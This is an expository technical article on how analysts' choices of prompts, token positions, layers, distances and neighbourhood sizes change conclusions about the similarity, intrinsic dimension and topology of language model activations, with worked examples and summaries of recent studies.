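# How analyst choices affect conclusions about the geometry of language model representations

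## What is measured and where the analyst must choose

For each piece of text in its input, a language model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and updates it many times before predicting what comes next. Researchers call these vectors representations or activations, and study their geometry by treating them as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Depending on the study, they ask whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way, in how many independent directions the points vary, or whether the points form clusters or loops. The results support claims about how models process language, whether different models come to represent the world in similar ways, and whether a monitor can detect a harmful prompt from a model's activations alone.

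These measurements require analyst choices, which are settings that theory does not fix. A researcher must decide which prompts to use, which vectors to keep, how to measure distance and how many neighbours of each point to look at, and an equally competent colleague could decide differently. The question is how much a published conclusion depends on these choices.

### From a prompt to a matrix

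A tokeniser splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) studies four open models, including Llama 3 8B, each with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates.

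A layer has two parts. The attention part brings information into a token's vector from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they started from. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, in a model like Llama:

$$u_t = x_t(\ell) + \mathrm{Attention}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1(\ell)),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(x_t(\ell))\big), \qquad x_t(\ell+1) = u_t + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(u_t)\big)$$

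LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before the next part of the model uses it. The stream keeps its original scale, so an analyst can save a vector either before or after the rescaling. Pythia, another of the four models, differs slightly in that it runs attention and the MLP in parallel and adds both results at once.

The five-token prompt yields 5 × 33 = 165 vectors, or 675,840 numbers, if the starting vectors are counted as layer 0. The analyst selects some of these vectors and stacks them into a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per data point. Many studies keep only the vector for the last token of each prompt. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) give the usual reason in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. A token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector carries information about the whole input.

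### Three measures of similarity

Suppose two models process the same $n$ inputs, and their representations form the matrices $X$ and $Y$. The usual measures compare relations among the inputs rather than the vectors themselves, because a coordinate in one model has no counterpart in the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came out of neuroscience, where it describes a brain region or a model by the distances between its responses to a set of stimuli, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain. The analyst computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and correlates the two lists, often by rank:

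$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\{d(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

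where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores everything except who is close to whom. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in the first system, the score is the average share of neighbours that the two systems have in common, in the notation of Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*:

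$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

These measures can give very different scores for the same pair of systems. Suppose one system places four inputs A, B, C and D at 0, 1, 4 and 6 on a line, and another places them at 0, 2, 3 and 7. RSA with rank correlation gives 0.71. For CKA, the centred positions have inner product 23 and squared lengths 22.75 and 26, so the score is 23² / (22.75 × 26) = 0.89. Neighbour overlap gives 0.50 with $k=1$, because only A and D keep their nearest neighbour, and 0.875 with $k=2$. With $k=3$ it gives 1, as it would for any two arrangements of four points. A score therefore means little without its null baseline, the score that unrelated systems would get.

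Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, proved that RSA with squared Euclidean distances is identical to linear CKA if the analyst centres the two distance matrices and compares them by cosine similarity. Without centring, the two measures can give different scores. For example, if one system places three inputs at −1, 0 and 1 and the other places them at 1, −2 and 1, linear CKA is 0 but uncentred RSA with cosine similarity is 1/3. Williams shows that 1/3 is the lowest score this uncentred version can give for three points in a plane.

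Each measure also ignores certain changes to a representation. Linear CKA stays the same if the analyst rotates a representation or multiplies it all by one constant, but stretching individual coordinates changes it. Kornblith and colleagues did not want a measure that ignores every invertible linear change, because they proved that such a measure gives the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many coordinates as inputs. With 4,096 coordinates, this would apply to any study with up to 4,096 prompts.

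Measures that ignore the same transformations can still disagree about which models are similar. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models of about 7 billion parameters using four measures that all ignore rotation and overall scale. On a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the measures' patterns of similarity was only 0.35. Falcon looked unusual under two of the measures and much less so under the other two.

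### Three estimators of intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. A crumpled sheet of paper in a room still has intrinsic dimension 2. The estimators that researchers use most on language models rely on the fact that, when points are evenly spread, the number within radius $r$ of a given point grows as $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. Researchers can therefore estimate $d$ from the distances between a point and its successive nearest neighbours.

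Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into an estimator. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour,

$$\hat d_k(x)=\frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\big(\ln T_k(x)-\ln T_j(x)\big)}$$

They then average over all points. Using $k-2$ in place of $k-1$ removes a bias in large samples, and the two versions differ noticeably when $k$ is small.

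*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco et al., 2017) introduces TwoNN, which uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. For each point, the analyst computes the ratio $\mu_i=r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}$ of the distances to the second and first neighbours. When the density of points is constant, these ratios follow a Pareto distribution, $f(\mu)=d\,\mu^{-d-1}$, which depends on the dimension $d$ but not on the density. Facco and colleagues fit a straight line through the origin to the points $(\log\mu,\,-\log(1-F(\mu)))$, where $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios no larger than $\mu$, and the slope is the estimate of $d$. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate directly, $\hat d=n/\sum_i\log\mu_i$, where $n$ is the number of points.

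GRIDE, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derived from TwoNN, lets the analyst look further out. It takes the ratio $\mu$ of the distances to neighbours number $n_2$ and $n_1$, usually with $n_2=2n_1$, and finds the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely under

$$f(\mu)=\frac{d}{B(n_1,\,n_2-n_1)}\;\mu^{-n_1 d-1}\,\big(1-\mu^{-d}\big)^{n_2-n_1-1},\qquad \mu>1$$

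where $B$ is the Beta function. With $n_1=1$ and $n_2=2$ this is TwoNN again. In general no closed formula exists for the best $d$, and a computer searches for it.

We can try all three on one point whose four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, roughly as they might along a line.

| Estimator | Distances 1, 2, 3, 4 | Distances 1, √2, √3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, $k=4$ | 1.27 | 2.53 |
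| TwoNN | 1.44 | 2.89 |
| GRIDE, $n_1=2$, $n_2=4$ | 1.19 | 2.37 |

In the right-hand column the distances grow as they would on a sheet, and every estimate doubles. A real study combines thousands of points, which evens out the scatter of single points, but more averaging cannot remove the trade-off in choosing $k$. All three methods assume constant density out to the farthest neighbour they use, which favours a small $k$, but noise dominates the shortest distances, so $k$ cannot be too small. When Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral curve, a one-dimensional object, and added a little noise in three dimensions, TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99.

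### Persistent homology

Topological analyses look for shape that survives bending and stretching. Persistent homology starts by choosing a radius $\varepsilon$ and joining every pair of points no farther apart than that. Wherever a group of points is joined all round, the method fills in the group as a solid piece:

$$R_\varepsilon(X)=\{\sigma\subseteq X:\ d(x_i,x_j)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } x_i,x_j\in\sigma\}$$

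The radius then grows from zero, and the method records each feature as a bar that starts when the feature appears and ends when it disappears. Bars for separate clusters belong to the group $H_0$. Every point begins as its own cluster, so all these bars start at zero, and one ends each time two clusters merge. Bars for loops belong to $H_1$. A loop's bar starts when joined points close a ring around an empty middle and ends when solid pieces fill the middle. Analysts commonly read long bars as real structure and short ones as noise.

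The four corners of a square with side 1 give four $H_0$ bars that start at 0. Three end at radius 1, when the sides appear, and the fourth never ends. The sides also form a loop at radius 1, which starts an $H_1$ bar. That bar ends at √2 ≈ 1.41, when the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square.

Even in this small example, the result depends on the analyst's choices. If distance means steps along the two axes, the diagonal has length 2 and the loop's bar is more than twice as long as it is under straight-line distance. If distance means the larger of the two coordinate differences, the diagonal has length 1, and the square fills as soon as it closes, so there is no loop. Deleting one corner also removes the loop.

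### The choices in order

The analyst first chooses the prompts. Klabunde and colleagues ran their comparison on commonsense questions and on programming tasks, and the patterns of similarity between models in the two runs correlated at 0.34 on average. The make-up of a prompt set can matter even when its topic stays fixed. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated the dimension of representations of texts that end in a noun and of texts that end in a preposition. The estimate was higher for nouns in nearly every layer, but the texts ended in more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. With 25 words in each set and 400 texts per word, the estimate was higher for prepositions. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) note in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that analysts make choices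 like this before any distance matrix exists. The mathematical properties of a similarity measure describe what happens to the matrix afterwards, so they can't protect against the effects of these choices.

The analyst must also choose which token positions to use and what counts as a data point. An analyst can keep the last token of many prompts, keep every token of one prompt, or average several tokens into one vector (mean pooling). *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) averages the token vectors within each word and compares words within one story. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate dimension for each excerpt from its position among a fixed set of other texts. Two models' tokenisers may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, in which case the rows of their matrices do not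 match. Klabunde and colleagues used the final token partly to avoid this problem.

The analyst must also pick one layer, report all of them, or search for the best. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will tend to exceed a typical one by chance alone.

Normalisation and distance are hard to separate. Among the points (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) by Euclidean distance is (0, 1). If the analyst first scales every vector to length 1, (10, 0) becomes (1, 0) and is therefore the nearest. Cosine distance, which depends only on direction, gives the same nearest neighbour without scaling. The analyst can also subtract the mean of each coordinate, as CKA requires, or divide each coordinate by its standard deviation as well. RSA does not specify a distance, so two papers can both report RSA results but use different distances.

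The rules for choosing neighbourhood size vary unusually widely. Levina and Bickel averaged their estimates over $k$ from 10 to 20, for simplicity and reproducibility. Viswanathan and colleagues chose $n_2=4$ after inspecting a range of scales on a single prompt. Schulte and Rügamer averaged over six GRIDE scales, while Osman and colleagues reported six separately. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) uses a scale from the range where the estimate stays flat. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) uses the scale where the average over layers settles at its maximum, which may be a different scale. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) uses an algorithm to set a separate $k$ for every point. The meaning of $k$ also varies, so $k=64$ refers to the 64th and 32nd neighbours in Osman and colleagues' notation but to the 128th and 64th in *Triple Phase Transitions*.

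For nearest-neighbour methods, sample size affects the scale of the measurement as well as its precision, because adding points brings each point's neighbours closer. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN estimated the expected dimension of 2 in subsets of around 1,000 points. In larger subsets, the estimate rose because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them.

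The last choice is the summary statistic, the rule that reduces many numbers to one. If two points have local dimensions 1 and 3, their ordinary average is 2. Denti and colleagues' likelihood calculation leads instead to averaging the inverses and inverting the result, which gives 1.5. The analyst must also decide whether to discard outliers. On a heavy-tailed dataset of true dimension 20, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6.05 from all the ratios and 22.16 after dropping the largest tenth. On an evenly filled 14-dimensional cube, the same step changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91.

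### Which choices change a conclusion

Most claims in this field are comparisons, such as that one model is closer to another than a third is, or that one layer has a higher dimension than the next. A setting that raises every score by the same amount does not affect these comparisons. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore separate the common effect of a setting change from its differential effect. If switching from setting $a$ to setting $b$ changes the score of system $i$ by $\delta_i=s_i(b)-s_i(a)$, the common effect is the mean of the $\delta_i$ and the differential effect is their variance.

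Three models might score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 under one setting, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 under a second, and 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 under a third. Switching from the first setting to either of the others has a common effect of 0.10, the average change in score. Only the third setting also has a differential effect, because it changes the models' scores by different amounts, and here it reverses their ranking.

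Khaous and Wisniewski found a differential effect when they compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic layout of vowels. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. A strong trained model still scored higher than untrained copies of its architecture, but its lead fell by almost a third, from 0.317 to 0.224. An effect that shifts all scores equally would leave such comparisons unchanged. However, both common and differential effects can alter conclusions that depend on a fixed threshold, such as whether a similarity score exceeds 0.9 or whether a representation's dimension is high enough for a monitor to raise an alarm.

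A second distinction is whether two settings estimate the same quantity or different ones. The maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE all estimate the same local dimension, as Schulte and Rügamer point out, so when they disagree, at least one is inaccurate. Other choices change what is measured. The last tokens of 10,000 prompts show how a model spreads out different texts, while all the tokens of one prompt show how it spreads out the parts of a single text. Both results can be correct even if one rises while the other falls. A rough test is whether the two settings would agree given unlimited, noise-free data.

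Neighbourhood size can change what a dimension estimate describes. Levina and Bickel observe that a line with noise added is one-dimensional or two-dimensional depending on the scale, and that both estimates are informative. Osman and colleagues found something similar in text. When the same noun ends 400 of the texts, a point's nearest neighbours are mostly other uses of that noun, so the estimate describes how context changes the representation of one word. When every text ends in a different noun, the neighbours must be other nouns, so the estimate describes the vocabulary, even though the formula and $k$ are the same.

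A specification is one complete combination of choices, for example last token, layer 16, no rescaling, Euclidean distance, $k=32$, 10,000 prompts and a plain average. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification and reports the full spread of results. Two prompt sets, three token positions, four layers, three normalisations, two distances and five neighbourhood sizes already give 720 specifications. The spread is easiest to interpret when all the specifications address the same question, because a wide spread across different questions may only mean that they have different answers.

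## Mathematical results: what dimension estimates can and cannot track

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations usually rise over the early layers. Some researchers take this as a sign that the model is building more abstract representations of its input. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the dimension itself cannot be rising, because a neural network's layers are functions that never increase dimension. If they are right, no choice of neighbourhood size or prompts could justify the usual interpretation.

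### Why the true dimension cannot rise

The argument needs an exact definition of dimension. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the points come from and $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around the point $x$, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

On an evenly filled sheet, the probability of landing in a small ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^2$, so the ratio of the log of that probability to $\log r$ tends to 2 as $r$ approaches zero. The maximum-likelihood estimator, TwoNN and GRIDE are all designed to estimate this limit.

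A function is Lipschitz if there is some constant $L$ such that it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$. Linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation layers and residual additions all have this property, and so does any chain of Lipschitz functions. Suppose a layer $f$ is Lipschitz, and take a small ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. Every point in it ends up within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ holds at least as much probability as the original ball did. With $\nu$ for the distribution after the layer, and $\rho$ small enough that the logarithms are negative,

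$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)}\le\frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho+\log L}$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, $\log\rho$ goes to minus infinity and the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible. The dimension after the layer is therefore at most the dimension before it, so a layer can flatten a sheet into a line but not the reverse. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same result for the Hausdorff dimension, another standard definition, and for data that lie on several separate surfaces.

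Researchers who use these estimators often concede that their estimates are too low, but treat them as lower bounds whose rises and falls are still informative. This is justified only if the error is consistent from layer to layer. The error is not consistent if the estimate rises while the true dimension stays level or falls.

### A finite vocabulary gives dimension zero

A more basic problem is that this dimension is always zero for language models. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts of finite length are countable. Each prompt produces one vector at each layer and token position, so these vectors are countable too, and any countable set of vectors has dimension zero. If a vector occurs with probability $c>0$, every ball around it has probability at least $c$. As the ball shrinks, the numerator in the definition stays between $\log c$ and 0 while the denominator goes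 to minus infinity, so the ratio tends to 0. This proof does not need the Lipschitz condition, and it covers both trained and untrained models. It also makes the first theorem trivial for language models, since the dimension is zero at every layer and so never rises.

Computers also store photographs with finite precision, so the same argument would give every dataset dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer reply that a photograph approximates a continuous scene and that one image can change smoothly into another, whereas there is nothing between two words. This is a reasonable argument about which idealisation is natural, but no experiment could detect the difference. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of 20 tokens, and a typical study samples 10,000. The sample is far too sparse for the gaps between possible prompts to affect the distances between neighbours.

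### How an estimate rises when the dimension does not

All three estimators use ratios of distances. If a point's two nearest neighbours lie at distances 1 and 1.1, the one-point TwoNN estimate is 1/ln(1.1), or about 10.5. Doubling both distances leaves the ratio and the estimate unchanged. But adding 1 to both distances, making them 2 and 2.1, lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to about 20.5.

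Schulte and Rügamer found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They took the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and ran GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th. In all three models the estimates rose in the early layers. Distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts there, which pushed the ratios between them towards 1. In later layers the far neighbours moved away slightly faster than the near ones, and the estimates fell a little.

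The lengths of the vectors grew along a curve close to that of the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer consider this growth the likely cause of the rise. The number of coordinates could not explain it, because it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. The angles between vectors from different prompts could not explain it either, because average cosine similarity stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia through all but the last layer.

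Growth in length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because multiplying every vector by the same number changes no ratio. In the convolutional image networks that Schulte and Rügamer also tested, vector lengths tended to shrink with depth, but the estimates rose at first. The expansion must be greater in some directions than in others.

To measure this unevenness, they calculated how widely the variance spreads over directions. They centred the vectors, stacked them in a matrix $Z$, and divided the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$ by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The von Neumann entropy is then

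$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is 0 when all the variance lies along one direction and $\log m$ when $m$ directions share it equally. Entropy plotted against depth followed nearly the same curve as the dimension estimates in all three language models, rising steeply in early layers and falling later. The same held for the image networks.

The estimate and the entropy can rise together while the dimension stays fixed. For example, imagine 1,000 points scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.00001 wide. Neighbours along the strip are typically about 0.0005 apart, so the width hardly affects any distance. The points look like a line, with an estimate near 1 and an entropy near 0. If a layer then stretches the width by a factor of 100,000, the strip becomes a square, the estimate rises to about 2, and the entropy rises to log 2, or 0.69. The stretch is a Lipschitz function, and the true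 dimension is 2 both before and after it.

But entropy and dimension estimates measure different things. Points on a circle have dimension 1, and a neighbour-based estimator will return about 1 if given enough points. Their entropy is 0.69, the same as for the filled square, because the variance is equal in both directions. Entropy measures only the linear spread of all the points together, whereas the estimators use each point's neighbours. As Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge, earlier theory connecting dimension and entropy concerned a different entropy, defined on the surface where the data lie. The match in language models is therefore an empirical finding about the shapes of curves, and does not establish that the spread of variance causes the estimates to rise.

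### Bias at high dimension

Even when the true dimension is known, neighbour-based estimates fall short if it is high. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of increasing dimension and found that TwoNN and maximum likelihood fell further and further below the truth. Other values of $k$ did not remove the error. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, gives figures for GRIDE on 32,000 points spread evenly through a cube:

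| True dimension | Neighbours 1 and 2 | Neighbours 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 34 | 30 |

Doimo attributes the shortfall to the edges of the data. In a two-dimensional square, 19% of points are closer to an edge than a twentieth of the side length, and in a 50-dimensional cube 99.5% are. Part of the ball around such a point is empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the formula assumes. The error bars do not account for this bias. GRIDE with neighbours in the hundreds returned 1.930 ± 0.001 for evenly spread points whose true dimension is 2.

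A common remedy is to compare the data with simulated samples of each candidate dimension, which have the same bias. The estimator DANCo does this using both distances to neighbours and the angles between them. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) found DANCo the most accurate of ten estimators on 24 noise-free test shapes. However, the correction works only if the simulated samples resemble the data. When Huang and colleagues multiplied each point of a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud by its own random factor, DANCo's average estimate dropped from 71.9 to 22.8, although the dimension was still 70. A version that ignores shifts in the average angle returned 66.7. Unnormalised activations vary in length in much the same way, so this failure could affect studies of neural networks.

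Bias alone probably does not produce the rise over early layers. If all layers had data of the same shape, a downward bias like the one in the table would shrink the differences between layers but keep their order. Huang and colleagues found that, after calibration against simulated samples, estimates still rose and then fell across the layers of four image networks.

Bias can, however, change how large the rise looks. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, maximum likelihood gave estimates well below the true dimension of 100 on simulated data. On three language models, its estimates also varied less with depth than those of two estimators based mainly on the directions of neighbours. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of those two gave its highest average estimate at the middle layer and the other at the late layer.

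### Does self-attention meet the condition?

Attention is the one standard component that might break the theorem. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a token whose vector is zero, which attends equally to all tokens. A small change to that vector shifts attention towards some tokens, and the output changes faster the further apart the tokens are. For example, take three one-coordinate tokens at 0, $s$ and $-s$, with attention weights proportional to the exponential of the product of two tokens' values. The output for the first token then changes at a rate of $(2s^2+1)/3$. This rate is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$, so no single Lipschitz constant $L$ works for all $s$.

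Bounded inputs remove this problem, as Kim and colleagues note and Schulte and Rügamer repeat, and in practice the inputs are bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that layer normalisation confines the vectors entering attention to a ball whose size depends only on the model's parameters. They prove that within this ball the constant grows at most as the square root of the number of tokens, including for the masked attention that text-generating models use. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to the fourth root, so a text 16 times as long roughly doubles the constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a model has finitely many possible inputs, which are therefore bounded.

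So the layers meet the condition when treated as functions of whole prompts. Castin and colleagues define attention as a map from one sequence of vectors to another, but most dimension studies keep only the last token's vector. At each layer, that vector also depends on earlier tokens, so it is not a function of the previous layer's last-token vector alone. The theorem therefore does not establish how the dimension of last-token vectors in one layer compares with that in the next.

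A Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension of the last-token vectors without raising the dimension of the whole prompts. Suppose every prompt has two tokens, each represented by a single number. The first can be anything between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0. The last-token vectors then form a single point, which has dimension 0. If a layer adds the average of the two tokens to the last one, the last-token vectors fill the line segment from 0 to 0.5, which has dimension 1. This layer is Lipschitz, and the set of whole prompts has dimension 1 both before and after it.

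One condition in a study by Osman and colleagues comes close to this, using 10,000 texts that all end in the same noun. The last tokens start with identical vectors, so only attention to the earlier words can make them differ. For last-token vectors, the theorem shows only that their dimension never exceeds that of the whole prompts at the input. The theorem is also weaker for mean-pooled vectors, because the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next.

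The layer-by-layer theorem fits convolutional image networks much better than it fits last-token vectors in language models, because each layer's full output in a convolutional network is a function of the previous layer's full output. TwoNN estimates rise in those networks too, even within a single category of images, so the claim that estimates can rise without the dimension rising is well supported. For last-token vectors in language models, the case against the usual interpretation depends on the zero-dimension result, and therefore on whether dimension in the limit of vanishing distance is the right quantity to consider.

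### Dimension at a finite scale

There is a long-standing alternative, which is to define dimension over a range of distances instead of in the limit. For two radii $r_1<r_2$,

$$D(r_1,r_2)=\frac{\log\mu(B(x,r_2))-\log\mu(B(x,r_1))}{\log r_2-\log r_1}$$

If doubling the radius quadruples the number of points within it, $D$ is 2 at that scale, even if the count grows at a different rate at smaller radii. Doimo likewise treats intrinsic dimension as an explicit function of scale. For points along a noisy spiral in the plane, the estimate is 2 when the distance between neighbours is smaller than the noise, and 1 when it is more than ten times the size of the noise.

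Neither theorem rules out a rise in finite-scale dimension. For the stretched strip, it rose from 1 before the layer to 2 after it, which reflected a real change in how the points were arranged. The Lipschitz proof depends on $\log L$ becoming negligible, which happens only at distances far smaller than $1/L$. If each of 32 layers can stretch some distances tenfold, the whole stack may stretch them by a factor of up to $10^{32}$, and no sample has neighbours close enough for the limit to apply. Any function on a finite set of distinct points is Lipschitz for some $L$, so the condition alone does not limit how estimates from 10,000 prompts can change.

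Osman and colleagues take this second view. They cite Schulte and Rügamer's criticism but regard both their one-word and their whole-vocabulary estimates as meaningful, each as a claim about a particular scale. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* uses the 1,000 nearest of 15,000 reference texts, mainly because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates. A neighbourhood containing a fifteenth of the texts is hardly local, and the paper's authors caution that a stable estimate need not be a local one.

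The scale of an estimate depends on the number and choice of prompts as well as on $k$, so reporting $k$ alone does not specify it. Analysts comparing layers must also choose whether to fix $k$ or the radius. If a layer doubles all distances, fixing $k$ leaves the estimate unchanged, while fixing the radius means examining a smaller part of the data. Fixing $k$ seems the better default for layer comparisons, since researchers usually don't want to detect a uniform change of size.

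The two views also lead to different tests of an estimator. Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement, that estimates should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This test is sound for limiting dimension, but for finite-scale dimension it would reject an estimator whose estimate correctly rose when the strip became a square. If a paper reports only that "dimension peaks in the middle layers", readers cannot tell which test applies. It could instead report that the last-token vectors of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts have a higher GRIDE estimate at layer 15 than at layer 2, using the 32nd and 64th neighbours. That claim can be true even though the limiting dimension is zero at both layers. If the first and second neighbours gave a different result, the claim would still stand, but it would not hold at every scale.

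## Controlled tests of neighbourhood size

When changing the neighbourhood size $k$ changes the dimension estimate, the first estimate may have been unreliable, or the new one may describe something else. Data whose clusters are known in advance help distinguish these possibilities. Osman and colleagues built such data by controlling the number of different final words across their texts.

### Eleven sets of texts

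They took passages from Wikipedia, each with three full sentences and part of a fourth that stopped at a noun. From these they made eleven sets of 10,000 passages. Every passage in one set ended in the same noun, and every passage in another ended in a different noun. The other nine sets used 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 different final nouns, with the same number of passages for each noun. The preceding text always varied, so the sets differed only in how many different nouns ended their passages.

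Osman and colleagues saved the last token's vector at every layer of Qwen3-8B and ran GRIDE with $k$ = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. GRIDE uses two neighbours, the $k$-th nearest and the $k/2$-th nearest. They repeated the experiment on seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

At every $k$, the sets with few nouns had low estimates and the sets with many nouns had high ones. As the number of nouns increased, the estimate fell within the low group but rose within the high group. One set lay between the groups, a different one for each $k$.

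### Where the transition falls

Counting predicts which set this will be. If $N$ passages end in $n$ nouns, with $m=N/n$ passages per noun, each passage shares its noun with $m-1$ others. Suppose the model places uses of the same noun closer together than uses of different nouns. When $k<m$, both of GRIDE's neighbours can share the passage's noun. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime, in which the estimate describes how context changes the representation of one word. When $k/2\ge m$, both neighbours must end in other nouns. This is the global regime, in which the estimate describes how the model arranges its vocabulary. Between these regimes, the nearer neighbour can share the noun but the farther one cannot.

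The transition therefore begins at $k=m$, or

$$n_{\text{transition}}=\frac{N}{k}$$

With $N=10{,}000$ and $k=128$, this gives about 78 nouns. The set with 50 nouns has 200 passages for each, so it is local. The set with 250 nouns has only 40 for each, so it is global. The set with 100 nouns falls in between. The smallest possible share of neighbours that end in a different noun is

$$\rho_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{m-1}{k}\right)$$

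which is 0 for 50 nouns, 23% for 100 and 70% for 250. For each $k$, the formula places exactly one of the eleven sets between the regimes:

| $k$ | Transition begins at | Set between the regimes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 nouns | 1,000 nouns |
| 32 | 313 | 500 |
| 64 | 156 | 250 |
| 128 | 78 | 100 |
| 256 | 39 | 50 |
| 512 | 20 | 25 |

If this account is right, the transition should depend only on the ratio $k/m$. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against $k/m$, and the curves for all six values of $k$ coincided, with some scatter at the final layer. They found the transition at the predicted point in all eight models. It also appeared when they used maximum likelihood instead of GRIDE, and when the texts ended in a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

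When $k\ge m$, some of the $k$ nearest neighbours must end in other words, whatever the model does, so that part of the prediction could not have failed. But whether the two neighbours that GRIDE uses are among them depends on whether uses of the same noun cluster, which needed testing. Osman and colleagues measured the share of each point's $m-1$ nearest neighbours that had the same noun. This share was close to 1 in early and middle layers, but in the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the sets with many nouns. That is still far above chance, but it means most of these neighbours end in other words, even at a $k$ that the formula counts as local.

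### Why the order reverses

Osman and colleagues conjecture that, in the local regime, fewer nouns means more passages per noun, so the sample covers more of the ways context can change a word. In the global regime, they suggest that more nouns makes neighbours differ from one another in more independent directions. This second effect levels off. At $k=512$, other words make up at least 99.4% of neighbours with 2,500 nouns and 99.8% with 5,000, and the two curves are almost the same.

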